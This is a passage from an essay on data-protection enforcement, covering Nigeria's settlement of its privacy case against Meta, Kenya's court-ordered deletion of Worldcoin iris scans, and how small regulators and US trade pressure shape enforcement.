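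A shutdown would also hurt Nigerians immediately. DW's *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million over data violations* (2024) reports more than 50 million WhatsApp users in the country. A shopkeeper who takes orders through WhatsApp would lose her customers' messages that day, while the benefits of stricter privacy rules would come slowly and be harder to see. Meta can therefore pressure a regulator by threatening to leave, even if it doesn't intend to.

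### How Nigeria settled the privacy case

Meta sued the NDPC in March 2025, arguing that it had not received a fair hearing. The judge refused to suspend the orders while the case was pending. On 3 October, the day he was due to rule, both sides told him they had agreed to settle. They signed the terms on 30 October, and the court adopted them on 3 November.

The terms were largely unknown to the public until the newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies. *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), its account published on allAfrica, compares them with the original orders.

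| Subject | Orders of February 2025 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural advertising | Get express and specific consent | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Data sent abroad | Only with the NDPC's approval | Provide safeguards |
| Data about non-users | Stop collecting it from users | Not specifically addressed |
| Impact assessment | Cover effects on human rights and democracy | Follow the existing law |
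| Opportunities for Nigerian users and businesses | Similar to those in Europe and the US | Not mentioned |
| Payment | $32.8 million | The NDPC's legal fees |

PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* reports instead that Meta paid the money. Premium Times's account is more convincing because the $32.8 million was part of the February orders, and the passages PPC Land quotes show that the NDPC set those orders aside and released Meta from its claims.

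Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards, and its other commitments were duties it already had under Nigerian law. The NDPC can pursue new violations but cannot reopen this dispute.

The NDPC's spokesperson defended the deal as a way to correct conduct instead of just collecting fines, and said the authority aimed "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". He pointed to privacy campaigns on Meta's platforms. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a Nigerian data protection lawyer, saw no strong evidence that Meta had changed how it treated Nigerians' data. Ndatse added that the privacy settings Nigerians have are part of a worldwide system, and that stricter regulators such as Europe's have shaped that system.

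If that is correct, Nigerians' present protection may come more from the EU than from the NDPC. That would not show that Meta's warning caused the retreat, because the NDPC may also have feared losing in court. A judgment that it had denied Meta a fair hearing would have weakened its later cases.

### Kenya's ruling against Worldcoin

Worldcoin, now called World, is a project to give everyone a digital identity that proves they are human. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity. A person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code so the system can recognise anyone who tries to register twice. In Kenya, participants received tokens worth about $50.

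Tools for Humanity described the first phase of the project to Kenya's data protection commissioner as a "field test or machine learning phase". Besides registering people, the company could therefore have used the scans to develop AI.

The commissioner's office discovered the scanning in March 2022. That June it told the company to restrict its processing for at least 60 days, and longer if it had not shown a clear legal basis by then. On 14 September the company's lawyers wrote that it would go ahead with processing sensitive data. The next day the commissioner's office registered the company's German arm as a data controller, an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. The office cancelled the registration only in September 2023, after long queues for the Orb in Nairobi had alarmed the public and the government had suspended the project.

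In the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024), the judge noted that the data was already abroad, with iris codes in the United States and images in Italy or South Africa. He ordered the company to preserve the data for the investigation. He also blamed the commissioner's "laxity" for allowing the collection, and dismissed the late cancellation as an attempt to cover up negligence.

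#### The 2025 judgment

Civil society groups led by the Katiba Institute, which works on Kenya's constitution, brought the case that ended in deletion. Tools for Humanity objected that the groups had no standing to sue and should have gone to the data protection commissioner first. It also said that it had submitted an impact assessment in 2022 and that people had taken part voluntarily.

Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected these arguments on 5 May 2025 in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). She held that the groups could not use the complaints procedure in the Data Protection Act, which is only for people whose own data is at stake. They could go straight to court because Kenya's constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest. This part of the judgment may still matter after the dispute over the Orb ends, because people who queued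 for $50 in tokens were unlikely to hire lawyers themselves.

She found that the company had failed to carry out a proper impact assessment, begun collecting data before it registered, and sent data abroad without showing that it met the legal conditions. The consent was also invalid, because the tokens pressured poor people to agree, the company asked for one consent to cover several purposes, and Orb operators often accepted the terms on users' behalf.

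The court gave the company seven days to destroy the biometric data under the commissioner's supervision. It also banned further collection without a proper impact assessment or with consent given in exchange for Worldcoin tokens. The company may return to Kenya if it meets those conditions. The company did not have to pay a fine or the other side's costs.

#### Whether the company deleted the data

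After the judgment, the Kenyan government disclosed an affidavit in which the company swore that it had deleted all the biometric data in 2023. Biometric Update's *Kenyan MPs want proof of biometric data deletion claim by World* (2025) reports that members of parliament asked who had checked the deletion and were told that officials were still trying to verify it.

The date is hard to reconcile with the court record. On 14 August 2023 a judge barred the company from losing, modifying or "in any way dealing with" the data until the court had heard the application to preserve it, which it did that December. On 1 September the company wrote that the data was securely stored, and later that month it told the court there was no risk of deletion. If the company did delete everything before the end of the year, it probably broke the August order, and the data was already gone when a judge told the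 company in January 2024 to preserve it.

On 20 January 2026, eight months after the court's deadline, the commissioner confirmed that the company had deleted all biometric data collected from Kenyans. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the confirmation followed a comprehensive compliance audit. Dawan Africa's *Worldcoin confirms deletion of Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling* (2026) notes that independent public verification has been limited, so outsiders still have to trust the commissioner's office, which a judge had criticised for its handling of the same company.

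The order also covered only biometric data. The American orders against Everalbum and others required companies to delete models as well, but the Kenyan judgment does not mention models. If the company trained its recognition software on Kenyan scans, it could keep the improved software.

The case affected more than 300,000 Kenyans, about 3% of the 10 million sign-ups World reported worldwide in early 2025. Losing their data had little effect on the network as a whole. But World had not resumed operations in Kenya by January 2026, and other regulators have also acted against it. Thailand ordered it to delete 1.2 million records in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Data Protection Committee ordered suspension and deletion of iris-scan records*.

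### Borrowed laws with local uses

When Tools for Humanity relied on several legal grounds at once, the Kenyan commissioner's office replied that Kenyan regulations allow only one for each use of data, regardless of what European guidance suggested. It also rejected the company's claim of legitimate interest because less intrusive methods could achieve the same aim. Justice Aburili cited two European judgments but based her decision on Kenya's constitution.

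These cases are good evidence against the strong claim that imported rules serve only those who wrote them. No European company or regulator obviously gained when Kenya banned token payments for iris scans or Nigeria demanded equal treatment for its WhatsApp users. Nora Mbagathi, the director of the Katiba Institute, described Africans as "an extractable data source" for companies developing new technology, and the borrowed law gave her organisation a way to resist this treatment.

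The cases are weaker evidence of how often regulators enforce these laws. They became well known because an authority acted, and there are no judgments about companies that were never investigated. Okolo and Raji's point about dependence also holds in a narrower form, because a country can adapt a foreign law to its own purposes and still lack the staff to apply it.

### Small authorities and large companies

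The Kenyan commissioner's office registered Tools for Humanity without the checks that a judge later thought necessary. The FCCPC needed technical help from Nigeria's information technology agency, and its investigation of Meta with the NDPC took 38 months. During that time Meta could keep collecting data under its existing terms.

Fines do not close the gap. Meta takes in $220 million in less than ten hours, based on the advertising revenue PPC Land reports for the third quarter of 2025. Brazil's law limits a fine to 50 million reais per violation, about $9 million in 2024, whereas the GDPR's limit rises with a company's worldwide turnover. Brazil's suspension was more effective than its daily fine would suggest because it stopped Meta from using data it wanted. A regulator with a small budget may do better to interrupt a company's use of data than to argue for years over a fine.

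More money would still help. When Brazil turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency in September 2025, it also provided for 200 specialist positions. A regulator without staff who can inspect a company's systems has to rely on the company's word that it has obeyed an order to stop training on people's posts.

### Pressure through trade

Companies can also benefit from their home government's power over trade. On 9 July 2025 President Trump wrote to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, threatening a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. The letter was largely about the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, Lula's predecessor, but in it Trump also complained of "attacks on the Digital Trade activities of American Companies" and announced an investigation into Brazil's trade practices, which American officials opened within a week. In August Trump threatened tariffs against any country whose digital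 taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies.

This pressure cannot explain why the ANPD let Meta resume training, since that happened a year earlier, before Trump returned to office. The timing fits Nigeria's settlement better, but Premium Times does not mention trade in its account of the deal. Meta's lawsuit and shutdown warning are more direct explanations.

The threat also did not stop Brazil from regulating. The tariff took effect in August 2025, with many exemptions. Less than a year later, the ANPD was preparing to monitor how internet companies carried out their duties under two new decrees. The ANPD's *Nota Informativa 3* (2026) schedules the first stage for June and July 2026 and refers to the agency's new powers to regulate, inspect and punish. Brazil has a large home market and many other customers for its exports. A smaller country that sells much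 of what it makes to the United States would find it harder to take the same risk.
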